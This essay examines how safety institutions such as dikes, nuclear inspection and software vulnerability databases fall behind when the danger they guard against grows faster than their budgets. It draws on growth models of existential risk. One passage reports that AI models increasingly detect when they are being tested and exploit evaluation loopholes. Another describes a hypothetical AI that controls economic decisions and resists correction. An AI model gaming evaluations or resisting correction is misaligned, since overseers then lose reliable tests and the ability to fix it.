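# Sustaining safety institutions when the strength they need keeps growing

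## What does it mean for a safeguard to need ever more strength?

A safeguard is anything set up to prevent or limit a harm, such as a device, a rule, a test or an organisation. Safeguards often fail through neglect or error, but they can also become inadequate without either, because the danger grows while the safeguard stays the same. Flood engineers have dealt with this problem for generations. The bodies that oversee software security, biotechnology and advanced artificial intelligence probably face a faster version of it, with a much shorter record to learn from.

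The plainest case is a dike on sinking land beside a rising sea. TU Delft's *Flood Defences*, a Dutch course text, defines a dike as a soil structure high and strong enough to hold back water in extreme conditions. The height and strength it needs increase as the sea rises and the land sinks. On the Dutch coast, the sea rose by about 1.8 millimetres a year until 1993 and has risen by about 3.1 millimetres a year since, according to the climate portal Klimaatadaptatie Nederland. Land can sink faster than that. Hessel, Bakema and colleagues report 50 years of measurements at 29 Dutch peat sites in *The relationship between ditch water level and peat subsidence*. The surface there dropped by an average of 7 millimetres a year.

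An imaginary dike that nobody ever raises shows the effect of both rates. Its crest starts 5 metres above today's average sea level, and the worst storm it must hold back raises the water to 4 metres. After 50 years, the crest has dropped to 4.65 metres and the storm water reaches about 4.16. After 99 years, the two meet at about 4.3 metres. The dike is then too low, even if the maintenance crew has mown the grass, repaired every crack and kept it in its original condition.

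Four terms describe what happened:

- Load is the demand that the danger places on a safeguard at a given time. Here it is the height of the storm water.
- Capacity is the load that the safeguard can carry with its present money, people, powers and condition. Here it is the height of the crest.
- Margin is capacity divided by load. The dike starts at 5/4, or 1.25, and ends at 1. Below 1 the safeguard is inadequate.
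- Required strength is the capacity that would keep the risk at or below a stated level.

Flood engineers make the same comparison by subtraction. In the course text *Safety*, the height of the dike is the resistance, the water level is the load, and the dike fails when load exceeds resistance. A ratio is more convenient for safeguards whose strength can't be measured as a height, such as a team of inspectors.

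How strong a safeguard must be depends on the level of risk someone sets, since no dike can withstand every conceivable storm. New Orleans' defences are meant to withstand a storm surge with a 1% chance of occurring in any year. Congress paid more than $14 billion for new defences after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and the Army Corps of Engineers completed the last component in May 2018. Eleven months later, the Corps warned in its *Notice of Intent To Prepare a Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2019) that the system might stop meeting the 1% level as early as 2023. The soil was settling, the sea was rising, and the project's legal authority did not cover raising the levees later. In Scientific American's *After a $14-Billion Upgrade, New Orleans' Levees Are Sinking*, John Lopez of a local environmental foundation said residents saw the levee as "a static monolith".

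Later estimates replaced the 2023 date. *Shrinking post-Katrina levees need $1B in upgrades* (Frank, 2025) cites a later Corps evaluation that puts the shortfall at 2073, while a Corps spokesman told the environmental news outlet Grist that protection would last through 2057 if the agency has the money to raise the earthen levees every few years. The strength a levee needs is therefore a forecast, and here the forecasts differ by decades. Under all of them, somebody must keep adding earth. The Waterways Journal's *Corps Releases General Re-evaluation Reports For NOLA-Area Levee Lifts* (2021) describes plans to raise about 99 miles of levee through 2078, some stretches more than once, as part of work costing about $1.7 billion.

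### Dangers that fade, stay level or grow

Some dangers weaken with time. Caesium-137, a common component of nuclear waste, loses half its radioactivity about every 30 years, so after 300 years roughly a thousandth remains. Other components last far longer (plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years), and the container has to last as long as the waste is dangerous. But the radioactivity to be contained only decreases, so a store that keeps its strength has a larger safety margin each year.

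Other dangers stay level. Take a warehouse that holds the same 50 tonnes of chlorine year after year. Valves wear, walls rust and alarms break. All of these are losses of capacity, and good upkeep puts the capacity back. Because the load has not moved, a warehouse in its original condition is still a safe one. (If a town spreads up to the fence, the load has moved after all, and the owner can no longer rely on repairs.)

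Upkeep cannot keep a safeguard adequate against a growing danger, because it restores only the capacity that used to be enough. Suppose a hospital's computer staff install security updates within two weeks of a flaw becoming public. That was fast enough when attackers needed a month to exploit the flaw. By October 2025, according to the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the time available to fix a disclosed flaw had shrunk to days in some cases. In those cases, the hospital's staff would be too late even though they work as diligently as before.

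The dike on sinking land also faces a growing danger, but its load grows by millimetres, and engineers can measure the change with a gauge. The danger from engineered pathogens or advanced AI grows with capability, meaning what a technology lets its users do or what the system itself can do. Capability can increase quickly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Nobody has a formula for converting such a figure into the load on a safeguard.

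### How a margin disappears

A hypothetical example shows how quickly a seemingly generous margin can disappear. An inspectorate starts with capacity for twice its load. The load grows by 20% a year, while the budget, and capacity with it, grows by 3%. Within five years, the load exceeds capacity.

| Year | Load | Capacity | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 120 | 206 | 1.72 |
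| 2 | 144 | 212 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 173 | 219 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 207 | 225 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 249 | 232 | 0.93 |

After *t* years the margin is 2 × (1.03/1.20)^*t*, which falls to 1 when *t* = ln 2 / ln(1.20/1.03), or about 4.5 years. This happens even though nobody has made a mistake or cut the budget, and the inspectorate's accounts show five increases in a row.

Changing the assumptions helps less than one might expect. With a frozen budget, the margin would have run out in 3.8 years, so the 3% annual growth added about nine months. Doubling the founding budget, so that strength starts at four times the load instead of twice, postpones the date to about nine years. Budget growth of 10% a year postpones it to eight. Only growth that matches the load's 20% keeps the margin indefinitely. Disaster does not automatically follow when the margin reaches 1; hazard models describe how the yearly chance of catastrophe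 changes as protection falls behind.

### Three routes from capability to load

Greater capability can raise the load on a safeguard by giving more people the means to do harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. Suppose the rate is one in a million and human motives don't change. The expected number of people who would use the weapon is then a thousandth of a person if a thousand people have the means, but a hundred people if a hundred million do. A milder version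 of this is already visible in computer crime. Bengio and colleagues report that underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs.

A safeguard also needs more strength when each act it must prevent does more harm. Bostrom compares two projects, each of which takes five semi-skilled people a year. One produces a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons, and most cities would probably escape. The other produces a biological agent that kills billions from one release, and he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years. A police force that stops 99 of every hundred such groups does very well against the bombs but fails against the pathogen, because the one remaining group can still kill billions.

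Inspection can also get harder as the thing being inspected improves. Bengio and colleagues find that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. A testing team with the same staff and procedures then gets less assurance from each test. This could be counted as lost capacity instead of added load, but the margin is the ratio of capacity to load, so it falls either way. Flood engineers do not have this problem, because the water level does not depend on whether anyone is measuring it.

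These effects may well multiply. If each of the three grew by a little over 6% a year, together they would produce the 20% growth in the worked example, though each alone might look too small to justify a bigger budget.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's hypothesis is the best-known general statement of the worry. It is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition is roughly the present world order, and it has three parts:

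1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that almost everyone condemns.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves worldwide coordination problems, above all where states see vital security interests at stake.
3. Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

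In the terms used for the dike, the first two parts limit capacity, and the third ensures that somebody will test it. The hypothesis is that the required strength eventually exceeds that limit. It need not grow by a steady 20% a year. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, most white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), with perhaps a black one that destroys the civilisation that draws it. A single discovery could reduce a margin from 2 to nearly nothing.

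The harm can also come from people who aren't fanatics. Bostrom describes technologies that reward states for striking first, technologies that tempt millions of people into acts that are each slightly damaging but ruinous in total (he imagines a much worse version of global warming), and experiments with a hidden, unintended flaw. A safeguard that only screens for malicious individuals would miss all three.

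Bostrom considers the Vulnerable World Hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) proposes a rough converse, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that civilisation is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its end near-inevitable, even if it stays in the default condition. Nielsen treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range. He also points out that the laws of physics alone do not settle the matter, because whether a given molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on the immunity people already have. This matters for institutions because they can change that immunity. Bostrom's general remedy, far stronger policing and global governance, would have serious political drawbacks.

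### Whether capability raises the load on balance

Capability also strengthens defence. Bostrom allows for this when he describes vulnerabilities that open and then close once affordable protection exists. Researchers discuss this as the offence-defence balance, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains as a comparison of what each side must invest to win.

Most of the evidence comes from computer security, where attackers and defenders can often use the same tool. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that probes a network for weaknesses, which helps a defender fix them and an attacker exploit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which one system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 61%, across 54 million lines of code. A defender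 with that system would fix most of the flaws in advance, but an attacker with the same system would still find the 16% that it detected but did not patch.

An attack normally takes several steps, and the defender can notice any of them. With ten steps and a one-in-ten chance of detection at each, the defender would catch about 65% of attacks. This weakens the usual argument that attackers have the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to fix them all. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an attacker who must get past a series of defences before anyone detects the intrusion. If detection slows relative to the attacker's progress, the number of defences has to rise linearly to compensate, and small changes in their relative speed matter as much as exponential changes in the number of attacks. Defenders, unlike attackers, can slow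 everything down by requiring human approval for risky actions or by locking accounts.

Live trials give some support to the optimists. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI agents to attack and defend in hacking contests and counted a defence as successful only if the service kept running. On that stricter measure, the difference between attack and defence was not statistically significant. That doesn't show the two were equal, and both sides worked under the same constraints, which is rarely true of a hospital and its attackers. A theoretical model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points the other way. Both sides keep improving, and the attacker's advantage in the worst system-wide losses compounds. The model starts from a static advantage for the attacker, so it is better evidence of how an advantage would develop than of whether one exists.

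Biology looks less favourable to defence than software does. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that a very capable protein-prediction model might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. It also cites a review by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, which found that the effect of growing investment on the balance between attack and defence varied widely across military technologies. The balance therefore seems unlikely to shift the same way for every danger. Even within one field, the spread of a capability does not show which side gains, because attack and defence may depend on different kinds of performance, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) observes.

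*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) goes further and doubts that it is very useful to ask which side is ahead, since the aim is to push the balance towards defence either way. That is fair advice for people deciding which technology to build, but whoever sets an inspectorate's budget still has to guess whether its workload will grow, and how fast.

Any guess about whether technology will favour attack or defence has to allow for delay. Bengio and colleagues note that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools that lack standard quality checks, while attackers face no such constraint. A better defensive tool adds to an institution's capacity only after staff have bought it, tested it and learned to use it. The load on the institution can therefore exceed its capacity for years, even in a field where technology eventually favours defence.

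## How fast must protection grow to keep the total risk bounded?

An inspectorate whose margin has fallen below 1 faces a higher chance of catastrophe. Economists measure that chance with the hazard rate δ, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In an example from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is slightly below 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once.

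When the hazard changes over time, the probability of surviving until time *t* is

S(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(*s*) d*s*)

The integral is the area under the curve of the hazard, so a short period of high risk can do the same damage as a long period of low risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, call the whole area, from now to the end of time, cumulative risk. If it is finite, civilisation has some chance of never destroying itself. If it is infinite, that chance is zero. (They leave out natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, and cite an estimate that these threaten human extinction with a chance below one in 870,000 a year.)

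A constant hazard gives an infinite area, however small the hazard is. At 0.1% a year, survival over 1,000 years is e^(−1), or 37%, and over 10,000 years it is less than one in 20,000. A falling hazard helps only if it falls fast enough:

| Hazard, starting at 0.1% a year | Survival over 200 years | Over 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 82% | 37% | 0% |
| Falls as 1/(1 + *t*/100) | 90% | 79% | 0% |
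| Halves every century | 90% | 87% | 87% |

In the last row, the area is 0.001 × 100/ln 2, or about 0.144, and e^(−0.144) is about 87%. An observer would have great difficulty telling this path from the middle row's during the first 200 years. The hazard in the middle row also never stops falling, but it falls in inverse proportion to time, which is too slow to keep the area from growing without limit.

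### The hazard function

The survival formula does not say how much protection a society needs to get onto the last path. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a draft that later authors often cite in its 2020 version, connects the hazard to the economy:

δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−β)

- C is total consumption, which stands for everything the economy makes for people to enjoy, along with the risky technology behind it.
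- H is the total output of safety goods. Aschenbrenner's examples range from pollution control to non-proliferation treaties and laboratory protection.
- ε (epsilon) measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard. If consumption grows by 1%, the hazard grows by about ε%.
- β (beta) measures how strongly safety lowers it. If H grows by 1%, the hazard falls by about β%.
- δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level.

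C and H are totals, not amounts per person, because the danger from (say) greenhouse gases depends on all emissions together.

Taking logarithms of the formula and differentiating with respect to time gives the hazard's growth rate, which is ε times the growth rate of C minus β times the growth rate of H. To keep the hazard constant, H must therefore grow ε/β times as fast as C. Suppose ε is 1, β is 0.5 and consumption grows by 3% a year. Safety effort then has to grow by 6% a year, and its ratio to consumption doubles about every 23 years. If safety effort starts at 1% of consumption, it reaches 2% after 23 years, a change that might pass almost unnoticed. After a little more than 150 years, it equals consumption.

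But a constant hazard still makes catastrophe certain eventually. To halve the hazard every century, safety effort has to grow by about 7.4% a year instead of 6%. If the hazard starts at 0.1%, this faster growth raises the chance of surviving forever from zero to 87%.

As a benchmark, Aschenbrenner works out what happens when society spends a fixed share of the economy on safety. Consumption and safety then grow at the same rate, and the hazard grows at (ε − β) times that rate. If safety has the stronger effect on the hazard (β greater than ε), the hazard falls exponentially toward zero and the share never has to rise. In the example, ε is greater than β, and the hazard grows by 1.5% a year. A hazard of 0.1% then doubles in 46 years, and the chance of surviving 200 years is 28%, compared with 82% if the hazard stayed constant.

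Aschenbrenner calls ε − β the scale effect of existential risk and says that in a sense it describes how fragile the world is. A large value describes a world roughly like the one in Bostrom's hypothesis. Nobody has measured either exponent for risks of this kind, and there is no strong reason to expect them to stay constant. For example, ε would fall if consumers moved to safer products, and β would probably rise if a discovery made pathogens easy to detect. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying the assumptions behind a claim about safety budgets than for setting a budget.

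### The existential risk Kuznets curve

Aschenbrenner argues that a society would let its safety effort outgrow everything else because people get richer, and safety is worth more to rich people. He assumes that each extra unit of consumption brings less satisfaction than the one before. If, for example, the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of consumption, then when consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much. Giving up 1% of consumption now means giving up twice as many dollars, so it hurts half as much as before. A year of life is still worth at least what it was. The society will therefore give up a larger share of its consumption for the same reduction in risk, even if it is impatient and cares nothing for later generations.

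In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that if people value a life at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, more than a year's output per person. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk and how much spending could reduce it. The best level of spending averaged about 8% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was small or spending barely reduced it. Jones treats the danger as a single event, so his result doesn't show how fast spending should grow.

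Over a long period, the change in priorities can produce what Aschenbrenner calls a Kuznets-style curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution first rises with national income and then falls. A poor society accepts risky technologies because it badly needs the consumption, so the hazard rises. As it grows richer, it can afford to buy safety faster than its technology creates danger, and the hazard falls, possibly fast enough to keep the total area under the hazard curve finite. The years around the peak are a "time of perils", an idea Aschenbrenner traces to Carl Sagan and Derek Parfit.

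In one case in Aschenbrenner's model, safety lowers risk at least as strongly as consumption raises it, and the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer. The shares of workers and scientists serving consumers then both fall towards zero, although consumption per person keeps growing. At the other extreme, if the scale effect is large and research yields less and less, catastrophe may be unavoidable however much society spends on safety.

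In this model, faster growth makes the next few years more dangerous, but it also brings forward the time when people are rich enough to buy a lot of safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth may help because it leaves fewer years of risk overall, even though each of those years is riskier.

### How the later version treats speed

Aschenbrenner later rewrote the paper with the economist Philip Trammell. Their 2024 version replaces the separate stock of safety goods with one policy choice. Technology, A, sets the most that society could consume. Society consumes a fraction *x* of that and gives up the rest for safety, by banning risky production or paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard becomes

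δ = δ̄ · A^α · *x*^β

where α (alpha) measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β now measures how strongly it responds to the fraction consumed. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe the 2025 version as using the same kind of policy choice, and report its conclusion that humanity can avoid extinction only if *x* falls towards zero fast enough.

A society can keep lowering *x* without becoming poorer. Suppose α is 1, β is 2 and technology grows by 2% a year. If *x* falls by 1% a year, the hazard stays constant and consumption still grows by 1% a year. To halve the hazard every century, *x* has to fall by about 1.35% a year. After a century at that rate, a society that began by consuming nearly everything it could would be giving up about three quarters of its potential consumption, but would still consume almost twice as much as at the start.

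The argument for speed doesn't depend on this policy model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner first assume that the hazard depends only on the level of technology. They then add up the risk by technology level instead of by year, so the risk at each level is its hazard multiplied by the time spent there. If a stretch of technology has a hazard of 0.2% a year and takes a century to cross, the cumulative risk is 0.2 and the chance of survival is 82%. Crossing it in 50 years lowers the cumulative risk to 0.1 and raises the chance of survival to 90%. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because the hazard would then continue forever. They compare stopping to returning the world to 1924 over and over. The yearly risk might have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again each time.

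This reasoning covers what they call state risk, the danger of having a technology around. They call any danger from developing it transition risk. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner leaves the total transition risk unchanged, while never doing them would avoid it. But faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation", according to the December 2025 version as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Strictly convex means that doubling the rate of experimentation more than doubles the added hazard, provided there is none when experimentation stops.

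In a toy calculation, the two kinds of risk together determine the safest speed. Crossing a unit stretch of technology at speed *v* takes 1/*v* years, so a state risk of *a* per year adds *a*/*v*. If the experiments add a hazard of *b* × *v*² per year, they add *b* × *v* over the crossing. The sum is smallest when *v* is the square root of *a*/*b*. Standing still is safest only if *a* is zero, which would mean that the present world contains no dangerous technology.

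Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025, December version, revised again in January 2026) claim that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth brings both more consumption and less cumulative risk. Growth above that rate would add risk, so their claim does not imply that acceleration is always safe. They also do not give the rate for the actual world.

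### Whether the safety arrives

The argument so far assumes that technology and protection speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample in which protection follows a separate timetable. Safeguards multiply the hazard by 1/(1 + *t*)², whatever happens to technology, while technology multiplies it by (1 + *t*)^*k*. The hazard is then proportional to (1 + *t*)^(*k* − 2). If *k* is 0.5, the area under the hazard curve is finite. If faster development raises *k* to 1.5, the area is infinite and the chance of surviving for ever drops to zero. New laws, trained inspectors and working international agreements plausibly take a certain number of years however fast the laboratories move, so the case for speed could fail completely for safeguards of this kind.

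In their policy model, protection keeps up because a planner chooses *x* with the whole society in mind. Real decisions about dangerous technology often have a different motive. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that fear of being conquered or outcompeted can drive spending on war and dangerous technology even when consumption is high. If he is right, getting richer doesn't reliably reduce risk, since a rich country can fear its rivals as much as a poor one does. This seems to be the most serious objection to using the result in practice.

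In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model what happens without the planner, when firms racing to build artificial general intelligence each divide their resources between speed and safety. In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on which side of a cutoff the firms are on. Growiec and Prettner raise the related concern that a few political leaders or company heads may end up making the decision for everyone, and that their public behaviour suggests unusually little aversion to existential risk.

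According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people have mostly asserted the time of perils without a strong defence, and he criticised the model in an earlier draft of their paper. They concede that hoping for a reversal may look naive if technology has raised the hazard until now. They reply with the policy model, which they believe is robust to his criticism. It derives a rise and fall in risk from ordinary preferences, so nobody has to predict which inventions will save us.

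This improves on assertion, but much depends on the model's assumption that β is greater than α. If consumption is held fixed, *x* equals C/A and the hazard is proportional to A^(α − β), which falls as technology improves. The model therefore assumes that a society content with its present standard of living could use better technology to become safer every year. If α were greater than β, consumption would have to shrink as technology improved to keep the hazard constant. Anyone who doubts that the time of perils is temporary can doubt the inequality, and historical data can't settle whether it will hold for technologies that don't exist yet.

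Growiec and Prettner examine what happens if the safety spending never comes. They imagine that an advanced AI has taken over the main economic decisions, with its values locked in before anyone realised that growth in consumption was raising the risk of extinction. They remove H from Aschenbrenner's formula, leaving a hazard that rises with C^ε, and extinction becomes certain in the long run. They also try two milder versions:

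- The hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth adds only a fixed amount of hazard each year.
- The hazard rises with consumption but stays below a ceiling.

Neither changes the long-run outcome. As consumption grows, even the second hazard settles near its ceiling, and a constant hazard of 0.1% a year still means an expected wait of only 1,000 years. The setting is speculative, and the authors expect the usual Kuznets curve if the AI remains open to correction, because it would then notice the risk and pay to reduce it. Their result is best read as showing what happens when nobody responds to the rising hazard, and it would apply equally to a human government that failed to notice it.

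### Why safety work might come first

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives reasons to spend on safety earlier, whereas growth models tend to delay that spending until people are richer. Its model follows a single AI laboratory through a takeoff period, which starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The laboratory divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers, which corresponds to consumption in the growth models.

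Safety research builds up knowledge that protects against every later danger, but that knowledge has to exist before the most capable system does. In the scenario of Gan's companion paper, the final system's unprotected hazard is about 57 times the allowed monthly level of roughly 1%, so safety knowledge has to halve it almost six times. With all computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and all of them together take 17.2 months, while the whole takeoff lasts only 18 months at full speed.

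Gan finds that the ratio of safety computing to customer computing should start high and then fall, by at least 10% a month in the baseline as long as neither use runs into a limit. In Aschenbrenner's example, the ratio of safety effort to consumption had to rise for ever. Three assumptions produce the difference:

1. A lost unit of customer services counts the same at every date. The growth models let a richer society care less about extra consumption, which favours later safety spending. If Gan's customers valued services that way, the direction would also depend on how their share of computing changed.
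2. The danger ends with the takeoff period. Knowledge gained in the first month protects against nearly all of it, and knowledge gained in the last month against very little. If some danger continued afterwards, the ratio would fall more slowly, but under the baseline's other assumptions it would still fall.
3. Safety learning depends on the share of computing power it gets, not the amount. Total computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a given share serves customers better and better but teaches safety researchers no more than before. It is therefore cheapest to take that share from customers early. If the part of safety learning that uses computing power grew with the square root of the total, this reason would disappear.

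The result also requires that safety research doesn't become much more productive as AI improves. Gan calculates that its productivity would have to more than triple over the takeoff period before the ratio could rise. An increase that large may be plausible, since the model assumes that capability research becomes ten times as fast for the same computing power.

The paper's 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed is a scenario input taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and its alternative of 25% is also an input. Gan allows customers to lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. Early safety work then reduces the 75% to 51%, or the 25% to 14%. In both cases, cumulative hazard falls by nearly half (from 1.39 to 0.71, and from 0.29 to 0.15). These reductions depend on a judgment about how productive safety research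 is. Gan fitted that productivity to the same worked example by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%.

Gan's advice and the growth models' advice probably suit different kinds of protection. A method for making AI systems safe might keep working once someone has found it, and the baseline assumes that such knowledge never loses value. But somebody has to pay for inspectors and pandemic detection every year. Early research could reduce the yearly effort a society needs, but if the danger outlasts the takeoff period and grows with the economy, that effort still has to grow. In Aschenbrenner's formula, it has to grow faster than consumption whenever ε is greater than β.

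## Do budgets and staff follow the load?

In nuclear inspection and software security, the work has grown faster than the resources to do it. The figures cover decades for nuclear inspection and several years for the American catalogue of software flaws. There are hardly any figures on whether budgets for government testing of AI have grown with the danger.

None of these bodies can measure danger directly, but they can count the work they have to do, such as nuclear material to account for or reports of flaws to analyse. That workload can grow faster than the danger.

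### Nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The best measure of its load is the amount of material it must account for. The agency counts this in "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb. Slides published by the American Nuclear Society give a total of 212,814 significant quantities, probably for 2018. The total has kept rising. When the IAEA announced its results for 2024, its head of inspections, Massimo Aparo, predicted that "our workload will only keep growing".

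The agency's capacity comes mainly from its regular budget, which all member states pay into. The slides list the inspection part of that budget as 138.6 million euros. *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy "Boom"* (Findlay, 2025), a study for the American non-profit NTI, gives a figure of 167.7 million a year for 2024–25. That is 21% more, but inflation seems to have offset the increase. Findlay reports that the inspection budget grew by 12.5% between 2019 and 2023 while prices in the euro area rose by 17.6%, so the budget bought about 4% less in 2023 than in 2019.

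| Measure | About 2018 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| States with inspection agreements | 183 | 191 (June 2025) |
| States that also accept wider inspection rights | 134 | 144 (June 2025) |
| Checks in the field each year | 3,011 | more than 3,000 (2024) |
| Regular inspection budget, before inflation | €138.6m | €167.7m (2024–25) |

The number of field checks has barely changed. That could mean inspectors have become more efficient, or that they now look at each tonne of material less closely. But laboratory work has increased, with the agency handling 15% more samples in 2020–21 than in the previous two years.

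Counting reactors would give a different picture of the load, since Findlay cites 407 worldwide in mid-2023, 31 below the 2002 peak. But inspectors still have to account for fuel after it leaves a reactor, and they keep visiting a closed plant until the fuel has gone. Much of the current construction is in countries that already have nuclear weapons, where the agency has less to inspect. A nuclear boom might therefore add less to its work than one would expect from the headlines, and a decline would reduce the work only slowly.

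The International Atomic Energy Agency's budget is flat by policy. John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two heads of the agency, and John Carlson trace the policy to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of large Western contributors, in *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (The Korea Times, 2026). In the 1980s, the group began to impose "zero real growth" on United Nations bodies, which lets a budget rise only with inflation. It later moved to "zero nominal growth", which doesn't allow even that increase. With inflation at 2%, a frozen budget loses about 18% of its purchasing power in ten years.

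The agency's leaders have sometimes asked for more funding. World Nuclear News' *Amano calls for funding for IAEA safeguards activities* reports that Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, appealed for "a modest real budget increase". But in the programme for 2024–25, the IAEA's Director General described competing demands and unusually high energy costs, yet proposed zero real growth again. Since requesting an increase that members are sure to refuse achieves little, the official request may reflect what members will accept more than what inspection requires.

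### What the regular budget leaves out

Findlay lists the inspection activities that the 2025 regular budget does not cover. They add up to about €34.8 million, or a fifth of the budget, even without the work on Iran and North Korea. The list includes ordinary running costs for an inspectorate, such as €10.3 million for instruments and related services, €3.2 million for training and about €280,000 for disaster recovery.

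The agency asks individual governments for the difference, and they usually provide it. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also found that the inspection programme has had to rely on voluntary cash contributions. Because the regular budget leaves this money out, the agency's capacity is somewhat better than the 4% loss suggests. But Findlay notes that the agency is not allowed to use voluntary money for the core inspection posts in the regular budget, and has increasingly had to leave those posts frozen. Tilemann and Carlson add that donors can gain disproportionate influence over what the agency does.

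The agency's reply to all this is that better methods save effort. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a revised way of planning inspections:

1. Staff work out the routes by which a particular country could obtain material for a weapon, and estimate how long each would take.
2. They set a higher detection goal for routes that take two years or less, or that involve sensitive material such as highly enriched uranium, than for routes that take more than five years.
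3. They choose the inspections that meet those goals, and look for single visits that serve several goals at once.

By mid-2025, staff had applied the revised method to 45 countries. In almost all of them, the expected number of field checks stayed the same or fell. This is a gain if earlier plans spent time on unlikely routes, and remote monitoring and random visits can save more. However, the IAEA also describes the result as consistent with the need to stay within existing resources. A plan made under that constraint isn't evidence that the resources are sufficient. To find out, the agency would have to set its detection goals without looking at the budget and then publish what meeting them would cost.

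### When members pay late

An approved budget adds capacity only when the money arrives. In November 2025, the EU (2025) repeated the Director General's warning that late payments had caused a "serious liquidity situation". In May 2026, the EU (2026) told the agency's budget committee that consecutive budgets with zero nominal growth were real cuts and could not continue without affecting the agency's work. It still supported the draft budget for the sake of consensus.

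By June, the agency had only enough cash to operate until mid-August, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). More than half of the member states had not yet paid for the year. The United States and China together owe 45% of the annual budget, and Tilemann and Carlson wrote in September that both had increasingly failed to pay on time. A member loses its vote only when it is more than two years behind, so a government can pay many months late without penalty. In October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) described new American limits on funding for two leading non-proliferation agencies.

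Late payment harms an agency differently from slow budget growth. An agency can plan around a budget that shrinks by 1% a year, but if it may run out of cash in August, it has to postpone or cancel work it has already planned.

### The backlog of software flaws

Software security has a clearer measure of load. An international programme gives each publicly reported flaw an identifier, called a CVE. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database then add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products, which help security staff decide what to repair first. The load is the number of new CVE records each year, and capacity is the number the analysts complete.

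NIST (2026), the American standards institute that runs the database, reports that submissions increased by 263% between 2020 and 2025. This may be a mistake, because the CVE programme published about 18,300 records in 2020 and 48,200 in 2025, which makes the later total 263% *of* the earlier one, an increase of 163%. Even the smaller increase is about 21% a year, almost exactly the rate that exhausted the imaginary inspectorate's margin in under five years.

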